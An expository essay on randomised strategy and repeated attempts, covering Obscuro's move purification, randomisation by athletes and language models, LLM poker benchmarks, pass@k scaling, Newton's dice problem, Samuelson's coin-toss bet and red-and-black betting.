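Obscuro calculates a probability for each move but does not simply draw from them. It plays the most probable move unless it classifies its new plan as safe, meaning that the plan guarantees at least the result Obscuro estimated before the turn. If the plan passes this test, Obscuro may mix as many as three moves. Every move except the most probable must also have stayed in the mix throughout the second half of the calculation. Obscuro adds the probabilities of the excluded moves to that of the most probable one.

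Zhang and Sandholm tested these limits in a 1,000-game match between the restricted version of Obscuro and one that could mix any number of moves, whether or not it judged the plan safe, as long as those moves had stayed in the mix. The restricted version scored 70.2%. The next best of Obscuro's new techniques scored 58% when tested alone, and doubling the time per move gave a score of 52% to 57%.

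The indifference principle may explain this. If the probabilities are exact, leaving some moves out of the mix doesn't lower the program's expected result unless the opponent notices and adapts. If the probabilities are approximate, the mix may also contain bad moves that an exact solution would exclude. These lower the expected result every time the program plays them, and they are more likely to be among the moves with low probabilities.

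Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, studied this in poker programs that solve a simplified game and use the solution in the full one. They call it purification when a program plays only its most probable move (this has nothing to do with Harsanyi's purification theorem). Thresholding is milder, and removes only the moves whose probability is below a cutoff. One of their examples, with definite numbers filled in, gives Alice these payoffs:

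| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the simplified game leaves out Bob's third option, "right". In equilibrium, Alice then plays "up" a third of the time and "down" otherwise. But in the full game Bob always plays "right", and this strategy loses her an average of ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. If she purifies it and always plays "down", she loses only 1. Playing "up" some of the time made sense only in the simplified game.

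Purification can also make a strategy worse. Ganzfried and colleagues show that for any size of loss, there is a game in which purification does that much damage. They also generated 1.5 million random games with four moves per player and simplified each by deleting one move from each player. Against an opponent who played the full game's equilibrium, purification helped in 17.44% of the games, hurt in 11.48% and made no difference in the rest. A program that used purification also won a no-limit hold'em division of the 2010 computer poker championship.

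A more predictable program should be easier to exploit, but few of its opponents tried. Of the 17 programs in that championship whose authors described them, 15 played a fixed strategy. Obscuro's opponent in the test match didn't learn from earlier games either, so the 70.2% doesn't show how the restricted version would do against someone who had studied thousands of its games. But purification does not always make a program more exploitable. Ganzfried (2015) notes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that some thresholding made a limit hold'em program harder to exploit, and that there is little theory to explain this.

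Removing all randomness would be disastrous in Fog of War chess. Von Neumann's Alice could follow a fixed rule because Bob didn't know her hand. Fog of War chess has no dealt cards, so an opponent who could predict all of Obscuro's moves would always know where its pieces were. As White, Obscuro varies even its first move, moving the queen's pawn two squares in 66% of games and the queen's bishop's pawn two squares in 30%.

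Since good players have to take chances, even perfect play can lose to a random opponent. In matching pennies, a perfect player loses half the games against any opponent. In Fog of War chess, the white queen can come out early and attack the black king along a diagonal, often without Black seeing it. Always blocking the diagonal would restrict Black's other moves too much, so a good player sometimes leaves it open. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, all because one player had left such a diagonal open to the enemy queen. Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these games were consistent with optimal play. A random player could make the same attack at the right moment, but this is very unlikely, and Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against one.

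## Do people and language models randomise as the theory says?

Anyone with a record of a player's moves can check how well that player randomises. In theory, every move in the mix should earn the same on average (the indifference principle), and each choice should be independent of earlier ones. If a tennis player wins more points serving left than right, they should serve left more often until receivers adjust. If they tend to alternate, a receiver who notices can guess the next serve.

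A player can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Someone who strictly alternates heads and tails in matching pennies shows each side half the time, and earns the same from both as long as the opponent doesn't spot the pattern.

### Card games in the laboratory

In 1987 the game theorist Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for five cents a round. The two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a joker or one of three ordinary cards. Alice wins if both choose the joker or if they choose two different ordinary cards, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob plays the joker with probability q and the other cards equally often, Alice's joker wins with probability q and each of her other cards wins with probability ⅔(1 − q), which are equal when q = 2/5. A similar calculation shows that Alice should also play the joker two times in five, and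 she then wins 40% of the rounds.

The people in Alice's role won about 41%. But in 1990 James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-analysed the choices player by player and found individual errors that didn't show in the averages. Many players' choices depended on what they or their opponents had played before. People in such experiments typically switch too often. A fair coin repeats its last result half the time, but people avoid repeats, probably because a run of the same card doesn't look random to them.

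### Serves and penalty kicks

Five cents is a weak incentive, and few people practise O'Neill's game. Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders tested 3,216 serves from ten tennis matches, treating each server on each side of the court as a separate game. Servers won points at about the same rate whichever direction they served, as the theory predicts, but even these players changed direction more often than they would have at random. The same tests clearly rejected the theory for laboratory players.

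A small sample can pass such a test by luck. Walker and Wooders tested 40 games of about 80 serves each. If a server sends 40 serves each way and wins 65% of the points, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two win rates. A real gap of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed in one game, although a test of all 40 together is more sensitive.

*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) removed most of this doubt with data on nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players were closer to the theory than lower-ranked ones.

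Switching often is not necessarily a mistake in tennis, because a server should repeat a location less often than chance if receivers return better when a serve lands where the last one did.

A penalty kick in soccer is close to a single round of matching pennies, because the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing where the ball is going. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues in 2002 and could not reject equilibrium play. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, had a larger sample of 1,417 kicks. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of course slides, reduce his results to two directions, with these chances of a goal:

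| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

According to these figures, kickers should shoot left 38% of the time and goalkeepers should go left 42% of the time, which gives a goal in about 80% of kicks. In Palacios-Huerta's data, kickers shot left 40% of the time and goalkeepers went left 42% of the time. Individual players scored or saved equally often with each choice, and their successive choices showed no pattern.

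Results from American sports fit the theory less well. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both alternated between their options too often. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game. But their conclusions depend on harder estimates than the tennis studies need. A serve leads to a point won or lost, while most pitches and plays only change the situation for the next one, so researchers have to estimate the value of each situation.

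Economists also disagree about whether athletes can randomise outside their sport. Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, recounts the dispute. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional soccer players followed the theory in laboratory games. Wooders re-analysed their data in 2010 and found that players who had overused a card in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second. Their totals were close to the predicted proportions partly because of this correction, but the theory requires each choice to be independent of earlier ones. Levitt, John List and David Reiley gave similar games to professional soccer, poker and bridge players and found little sign that their skill carried over. Okano's own subjects, teams of two students, also played close to the theory, so people can apparently do this without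 a career in sport.

### Why language models repeat themselves

Language models can fail to randomise when asked to, even though they write by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities, so that the same request can produce different answers. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate requests for each probability. All eight gave the likelier answer nearly every time. When the target was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. When asked to choose between "sun" and "moon", Gemini strongly preferred "sun" at a target of 50%, but never chose it at 49%.

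Language models can state the right proportions even when their answers don't follow them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, 52% of its single answers would have had to change to match the target, compared with 3% when it described the whole distribution.

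Without a target, GPT-4o's choices were still far from random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of requests. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of requests.

A setting called temperature can even out a model's probabilities, but not by enough. In some of the tests, GPT-4o's most likely answer was about a million times as probable as its second most likely. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. Having the model reason step by step hardly helped either, because any "random" number it generated along the way was also biased.

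Much of the problem comes from later training to follow instructions. Three smaller models missed their targets by 19% to 20% on average before this training and by 34% to 54% after it. In a fourth model family, the error grew with each further stage of training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) also reports that models without this training randomise better, including in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could query the model beforehand.

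### Matching pennies and a random-number tool

In a game, a model has to find the right probabilities before it can draw from them. Yang and Zhang gave five models an uneven version of matching pennies in which the matching player should choose heads 40% of the time. The models worked out the right mix but failed to follow it. When Yang and Zhang described a similar game as a choice between a luxury and an affordable product, the models mostly stopped looking for a mix and tried to outguess the rival firm. In one answer, Gemini reasoned that it should go for the smaller prize because the rival would expect it to go for the bigger one, but a rival who expected this reasoning would beat it every time.

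Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models in a version of matching pennies where the prizes pull a player away from the right probabilities. Alice's prize for matching on heads is two, four or eight times a base amount, while Bob's prizes stay the same. The game is not zero-sum. Alice's mix has to keep Bob indifferent between heads and tails, so she should choose heads half the time whatever her own prize is. Bob should choose heads 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the time as her prize rises.

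Each open-weight model made 8,640 choices per condition and each commercial model made 2,160. All six models chose heads in at least 95% of their games as Alice when reasoning was turned on and the largest prize was at stake. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people in the same role chose heads.

With the smallest prize, where heads and tails should be equally likely, the models in Alice's role nearly always chose whichever move the instructions listed first. Foster had reversed the order in half of the requests, so the total was about half heads and half tails even though the models weren't really mixing. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a model can come close to the equilibrium frequencies and still be systematically exploitable.

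Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma, Qwen and Claude Haiku (Haiku only in Bob's role), the model calculated the equilibrium and then gave reasons for a single move. In one reply, the model wrote that it should flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives their average errors in percentage points, both when Foster stated the probabilities and when the models had to find them in the game. The last column shows how often they used the tool in games with the two larger prizes.

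| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Game, with tool | Used the tool in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 38% (largest prize only) |
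| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 7% |

Even perfect randomising would produce errors of one to three points in samples of this size, so the tool essentially solved the problem of drawing from stated probabilities. In the game, it helped only if the model used it and gave it the right probabilities. Gemma drew a number in 98% of games with the smallest prize, where it had no strong preference, but seldom when a larger prize made it favour heads. Nemotron usually drew a number but still played far from the equilibrium mix in Bob's role. An opponent who had studied earlier choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku or Luna.

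In programs like Ataraxos, the network only supplies probabilities and ordinary code makes the random draw. Language models that can run code can do the same. Yang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right proportions when explicitly asked for a program.

### Models that remember their choices

When Foster showed the models a record of their own earlier choices, they made much the same mistake as people. When asked for ten choices at 50–50, five of the six models came close to equal totals, but they switched from one option to the other 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas independent coin tosses would produce that split in only about 12 of 48. Like Wooders's soccer players, the models kept the totals right in a way that made their choices predictable.

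Yang and Zhang saw something similar when they asked for several answers in one reply. The second answer often offset the first, and with ten answers the totals varied much less than they would by chance.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six language models played 50 rounds against each other and against themselves in a version of rock-paper-scissors where paper should come up half the time. They changed moves in response to the last result, as people do, but did so more rigidly than people do.

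### Poker

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had 14 versions of language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Folding every hand would have lost about 65. The models mixed their moves much less than the program did. For example, GPT-5.3 reraised an opening bet only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know from a reraise that it held one of them.

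But the 16 big blinds don't include losses from being predictable, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents. All of the loss came from moves that a perfect player would never make in that position. Some of it had nothing to do with strategy, since GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands. The results in *PokerSkill* also leave out losses from being predictable. Its written advice cut GPT-5.5's loss against the same program from about 13 big blinds per 100 hands to 6.

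In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a variant of CFR beat every language model at limit hold'em and at a miniature form of poker, though some of the larger models were competitive with programs that don't aim for equilibrium. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a three-player version of Kuhn's game with 20 cards, but set the temperature to zero. The models could not randomise because at that setting they always choose the most likely word.

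### Have the public contests played enough hands?

Several public contests have had language models play each other at poker. They rank models by winnings, so a predictable model does badly only if its opponents notice. Many are also too short to measure general skill. Suppose luck moves a player's result by about 100 big blinds per 100 hands, a reasonable figure for no-limit hold'em. After N hands, the typical error in the player's average result is 1,000/√N big blinds per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and measuring that edge with a typical error half its size takes 160,000 hands.

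OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 contest between nine models with a profit of $36,691 after 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. That is 48 big blinds per 100 hands, with a typical error of about 16. o3 was probably better than the average entrant, but the winner of such a contest also tends to have been lucky, and the sample is too small to separate close rivals.

The 2026 contests varied widely in length:

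- Ohanian (2026), in *LLM Poker Arena*, ran 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands between six models. GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, far more than luck would explain over its 5,000 hands. A single match has a typical error of about 32, so it can reveal only very large differences.
- Vals AI's *Poker Agent* put 17 models through 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. If they played equally often, each took part in about 11,800 hands, for a typical error of 9. GPT-5.2's narrow lead could easily be luck.
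- Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a two-player tournament in February, which Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced. Big Al (2026), in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, quotes an interview title that puts the total at 900,000 hands. Even if 20 models had shared these equally, each would have played 90,000, for an error of about 3. That is enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not two that differ by only a few big blinds.

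Organisers can also reduce the effect of luck. Softmax runs a poker ladder for language models in which each shuffled deck is played twice with the seats rotated, so that good cards help both sides. Provost and colleagues used the method from *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). After each deal, and each random choice by a player whose strategy the organisers know, the method estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of the possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference. These corrections average to zero, so they favour neither side even if the estimates are rough. Provost and colleagues report that the method needs a tenth as many hands, which would reduce the 160,000 to about 16,000.

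## What changes when a bet is spread over several independent attempts?

A poker contest runs for thousands of hands so that luck averages out. Repeated attempts also help someone who needs only one success, because failing every attempt is much less likely than failing any given one.

Suppose Alice throws darts at a small target and hits it with probability p each time, whatever happened on her earlier throws. She misses once with probability 1 − p, so she misses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

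chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and chance of hitting every time = pⁿ.

If each throw independently has a 20% chance of hitting, ten throws give a player a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one hit. The chance that all ten hit is about one in ten million.

If a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, a single throw has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Expected values always add, and variances add when the throws are independent, so the number of hits in n independent throws has an expected value of np and a variance of np(1 − p). For Alice's ten throws, these are 2 and 1.6.

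Each extra throw helps less than the one before, since it matters only if all the earlier ones miss. Her first throw adds 20 percentage points to the chance of at least one hit, and her tenth adds 2.7. Improving her aim also helps less the better it already is. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that, for n attempts that each succeed with probability p, a small rise in p raises the chance of at least one success by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With ten throws, raising p from 0 to 1% adds 9.6 points, but raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02.

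Two players can be almost equally likely to succeed at least once in several attempts but differ widely in how often they succeed every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), language models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once and OpenAI's Sol completed 20, but Sol completed eight tasks on every attempt, while Gemini completed none that consistently.

When p is unknown, putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the answer more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. For example, if Alice hit the target twice in ten practice throws, this method puts her chance of at least one hit in five throws at 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate, which is the share of all possible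 sets of five practice throws that include a hit. Of the 252 sets, 56 contain only misses, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. If she had missed all ten, the estimate would be 0, but she might still be able to hit the target.

### One good attempt or two weaker ones?

Alice gives up nothing by making extra throws, but usually a player has a fixed amount of time, money or strength to divide among attempts. Say she needs one scholarship and has a day to write applications. If she spends the whole day on one application, it has a 60% chance of success. If she writes two, each has a 30% chance.

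Both plans average 0.6 scholarships, but two applications at 30% each give her only a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of getting at least one, compared with 60% for a single application. The nine-point difference is the 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance that both succeed, when she needs only one. Splitting further lowers her chance again if each application's chance shrinks in proportion to the number she sends. Six applications at 10% each give 47%, and the figure never falls below 1 − e^(−0.6) = 45%.

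This kind of splitting also raises the variance of the number of successes, from 0.24 for one application to 0.42 for two. Splitting the prize instead, with the same chance for each half, lowers the variance of the total winnings.

Two applications are better only if each succeeds with a probability q for which 1 − (1 − q)² is more than 0.6, so q must be above 1 − √0.4, or about 36.8%. An application given half a day's work must therefore be more than 61% as likely to succeed as one given a whole day's.

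The general test uses a quantity that adds up across independent attempts. Let p(s) be the chance of success with effort s, and define

g(s) = −ln(1 − p(s)).

An attempt with effort s fails with probability e^(−g(s)). If a player divides a total effort S equally among n independent attempts, all n fail with probability e^(−n × g(S/n)). Splitting therefore helps when n × g(S/n) exceeds g(S). In the scholarship example, g is 0.916 for the whole day and 0.357 for half of it. Two half-days give a total of about 0.713, which is less than 0.916, so Alice should write one application.

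If g grows in exact proportion to effort, splitting makes no difference. For example, if shooting stars arrive at random at a steady rate, two half-hours of watching are as good as one hour. If the first hour of work achieves more than later ones, splitting tends to help. If an attempt needs a lot of preparation before it has any chance, splitting the effort too finely wastes all of it.

Many real tasks need some preparation but then bring diminishing returns, so the best plan is somewhere in between. Here are some invented figures for an eight-hour day:

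| Hours per application | Applications | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 30% | 76% |
| 4 | 2 | 45% | 70% |
| 8 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The best length for an application is the one with the highest g per hour, which here is two hours.

Alice can also make her attempts one at a time and stop at the first success. If she has two applications, each with a 30% chance of success, she needs the second only 70% of the time, so she uses 85% of the day on average. Her chance of a scholarship is still 51%. Stopping early is useful only if she can do something else with the time she saves.

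Users of AI programming agents face a version of this choice, because many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs on 113 programming tasks to compare plans that allow one retry after a failure. With GPT-5.6 Luna, two low-effort tries cost 2.9 cents per task and solved 2.8% of tasks, while two high-effort tries cost 42.5 cents and solved 70.6%. Luna's low-effort tries are too weak to be worth repeating, since the same money would buy about 15 low-effort pairs, which would solve at most 35% of tasks even if every pair were independent.

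The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 59.6% of tasks for $1.69 with two low-effort tries and 79.9% for $6.04 with two high-effort tries. Starting with a low-effort try and making a high-effort one only if it failed solved 76.8% for $3.80, but this requires a reliable way to tell whether the first try failed.

### Newton's dice

In November 1693 the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three bets was the best: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two sixes with 12 dice, or at least three sixes with 18 dice. Pepys expected the 18 dice to be best, but Newton answered that 6 dice were. *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) recounts the correspondence.

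With 6 dice, the formula for at least one success gives 1 − (5/6)⁶ = 66.5%. The chance of at least two sixes with 12 dice is 1 minus the chances of no sixes and of exactly one, or 1 − (5/6)¹² − 12 × (1/6) × (5/6)¹¹ = 61.9%. The chance of at least three sixes with 18 dice is 59.7%. Newton calculated the first two chances exactly and said only that the third was "still less". George Tollet, another of Pepys's correspondents, calculated the third after much labour. Once convinced, Pepys said he would back out of a bet he had made.

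Newton also offered an argument that avoided the calculation. He imagined Peter, who throws 6 dice and needs one six, and James, who throws 12 and needs two. Peter wins whenever he throws a six, but James can throw a single six and win nothing. Stigler points out that this argument would apply equally to loaded dice, for which the conclusion that Peter has the better chance can be false. If each die shows a six a quarter of the time, James has an 84% chance of winning and Peter has 82%.

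Newton had overlooked the sixes that Peter wastes. In about 40% of Peter's wins with fair dice, he throws two or more sixes when he needs only one. James can use a second six from one group of dice to make up for a group without any.

The order depends on how the average number of sixes compares with the number needed:

| Chance of a six on each die | One six with 6 dice | Two with 12 | Three with 18 |
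|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 47% | 34% | 27% |
| 1/6 (fair) | 66.5% | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| 1/4 | 82% | 84% | 86% |

The more dice are thrown, the closer the proportion of sixes tends to be to its average. All three bets require sixes on at least a sixth of the dice. If each die is loaded to give a six with probability 1/4, the average is above that threshold, so throwing more dice makes a shortfall less likely. With a probability of 1/10 the average is below the threshold, and the player has a better chance with fewer dice because a small sample is more likely to land far enough above its average.

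Fair dice are the borderline case, since they average exactly the number of sixes needed. Stigler shows that the chance of rolling at least that many sixes is about one half plus 0.4 times the chance of rolling exactly that many. With more dice there are more possible totals, so any particular total becomes less likely. The chance of winning therefore keeps falling, and it approaches 1/2 according to MathWorld's *Newton-Pepys Problem*.

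### When the attempts are not independent

Suppose Alice's scholarship applications all include the same reference letter. Half the time the letter is so bad that every application fails, and otherwise each one succeeds with probability 40%. Each application still has a 20% chance overall, and ten applications bring two successes on average. But her chance of at least one success is ½ × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%, compared with 89% if the applications were independent. More applications won't help much, because the chance can never exceed 50%.

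Her successes now come in bunches, because she wins four scholarships on average with a good letter and none with a bad one. This raises the variance in the number she wins from 1.6 to 5.2. If she sent two different letters with five applications each, and each letter had an independent 50% chance of being bad, her chance of at least one success would rise to 71%.

She also learns about the letter from her failures. After three rejections, the probability that it is bad is ½ ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.6³) = 82%. The chance that her next application succeeds has dropped to 7%, from the 20% it would have stayed at if the attempts were independent, so she should probably look for a new referee.

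Dependence can also work in a player's favour, as when someone tries a lock's combinations in order. If a prize is in one of five boxes, a player who makes five independent random guesses finds it 67% of the time, while a player who opens each box once always finds it. Both average one correct guess, but the player who guesses independently sometimes picks the right box more than once and other times misses it entirely.

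An opponent who watches and adapts also breaks independence. Suppose Alice has a trick tennis serve that wins the point 20% of the time against someone who has never seen it, and its chance of winning halves each time Bob sees it. In ten tries, she has a 35% chance of winning at least one point with it, compared with 89% if the chance stayed at 20%.

If Alice tosses a fair coin to choose her side in each round of matching pennies, the rounds stay independent, however closely Bob studies her earlier play. She wins at least one of ten rounds with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

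Attempts at the same problem also share its difficulty, so an impossible problem affects them all, as a bad letter does. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a language model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. If every attempt at every fault had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that either a mixture of easy and difficult problems or correlation between attempts can produce this slower growth.

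Training a language model to succeed in one try can lower its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, when k is large. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with one try, but the original ones did better with tens or hundreds. In an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the later part of training raised success in one try from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut success within 256 tries from 75.2% to 70.6%. A problem with a one-in-eight chance per try is almost certain to be solved within 256 tries, so more practice on it can hardly raise that figure, but does make the model's answers less varied. Zhou (2026), in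 *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses were concentrated on problems that the original model solved less than a tenth of the time. Some training methods avoid most or all of these losses. When Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a model only on hard problems, its success within 128 tries rose slightly on two of three tests, while training on all the problems lowered it on all three. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that improved throughout its training, both with one try and with many. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found gains on both, and suggests that training narrows a model mainly when it has already studied worked solutions to the same problems.

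### Samuelson's colleague

Someone who cares about every dollar, and not just about reaching one success, has to weigh the size of the losses too. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. As Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, told the story in 1963, one of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. (He would have to play all hundred. A gambler who can stop on reaching a target has a different problem.)

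The standard deviation in this table is the square root of the variance, so it is in dollars:

| Bets | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 50% | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | $212 | 25% | $200 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | 17% | $1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $10,000 |
| 100, each a hundredth of the size | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | $100 |

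With a hundred bets, the colleague loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson objected that a small chance of loss is not enough to justify a bet, because the possible losses grow with the number of tosses. He assumed that the colleague maximises expected utility, which means assigning a value to each possible level of wealth and choosing the plan with the highest average value. After 99 bets, the colleague should skip the last one if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might then have. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. Anyone who would refuse a single bet at all these levels of wealth must therefore refuse the whole series.

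Samuelson also showed that always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose bet X wins $1 with probability 51% and loses $100 otherwise, while bet Z loses $1 with probability 51% and wins $100 otherwise. By this rule, X is better than not betting, not betting is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Z does better than X about 74% of the time, because X comes out ahead only when X wins $1 and Z loses $1.

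Samuelson advised splitting the bet instead of repeating it at full size. A hundred independent bets of $2 against $1 have the same average gain and maximum loss as one bet of $200 against $100, but a tenth of the standard deviation. Samuelson thought that insurance companies become safer in much the same way. Insuring twice as many ships doubles a company's possible loss, but sharing the risk on the same ships among twice as many owners of the company reduces each owner's risk.

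The argument is weakest in assuming that the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that someone who would accept the bet when richer might reasonably accept a long series of them. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel in 1983, and Lars Tyge Nielsen in 1985, gave counterexamples in which the value of money changes abruptly at the person's present wealth.

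Suppose each dollar below the colleague's present wealth matters to him 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts them. Samuelson's reasoning fails because the colleague would accept the second bet whether he had won or lost the first.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concluded that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, points out that Ross's conditions exclude a standard assumption in economics, that people's aversion to a given risk falls smoothly and steadily as they get richer. Whelan found that, under this assumption, a series can be harder to accept than a single bet. With one common formula for utility,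 a person must have at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once, and at least $1,103 to accept eleven of them.

Others have drawn the opposite lesson from Samuelson's theorem. They argue that if refusing a hundred such good bets would be absurd, then refusing one must be irrational too. Stefánsson replies in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that refusing one seems rational if the pain of losing $100 is stronger than the joy of winning $200.

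The colleague gave that reason himself, and it explains his choice better than his wealth does. Under Whelan's formula, anyone with more than $400, counting future earnings, would take the single bet, and a distinguished scholar surely had more than that. Someone who particularly dislikes ending up with less than he started with can refuse one toss and accept a hundred without contradicting himself. The law of averages alone would not justify accepting the hundred, because he must also be able to bear the rare large loss.

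## When is one large bet better than many small ones?

Samuelson's colleague had to accept or refuse a fixed series of bets, but a gambler with a target can choose how much to stake each time. Mathematicians study this choice in a game they call red and black, after the roulette bets. In this game, Alice makes even-money bets, which pay as much as she stakes. Each bet wins with probability p, regardless of earlier results, and she keeps betting until she reaches her target or runs out of money.

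Suppose she has 50 units and needs 100. An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so a bet on red wins with probability 47.4%. If she stakes all 50 units at once, that is also her chance of reaching the target. If she stakes one unit at a time, her chance is about 0.5%. With p = 0.51, small bets are better instead:

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 100 if p = 18/38 | Chance if p = 0.51 |
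|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| 25 | 44.8% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 37.1% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 88.1% |

### The formula for unit bets

Let f(x) be Alice's chance of reaching a target of a units when she has x and makes unit bets, and let q = 1 − p. After one bet she has either x + 1 or x − 1, so

f(x) = p × f(x + 1) + q × f(x − 1).

Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

p × (f(x + 1) − f(x)) = q × (f(x) − f(x − 1)).

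Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to her chance as the unit before it. Call this ratio r. Her chance is 0 with no money and 1 at the target, so adding up the steps gives

f(x) = (rˣ − 1)/(rᵃ − 1).

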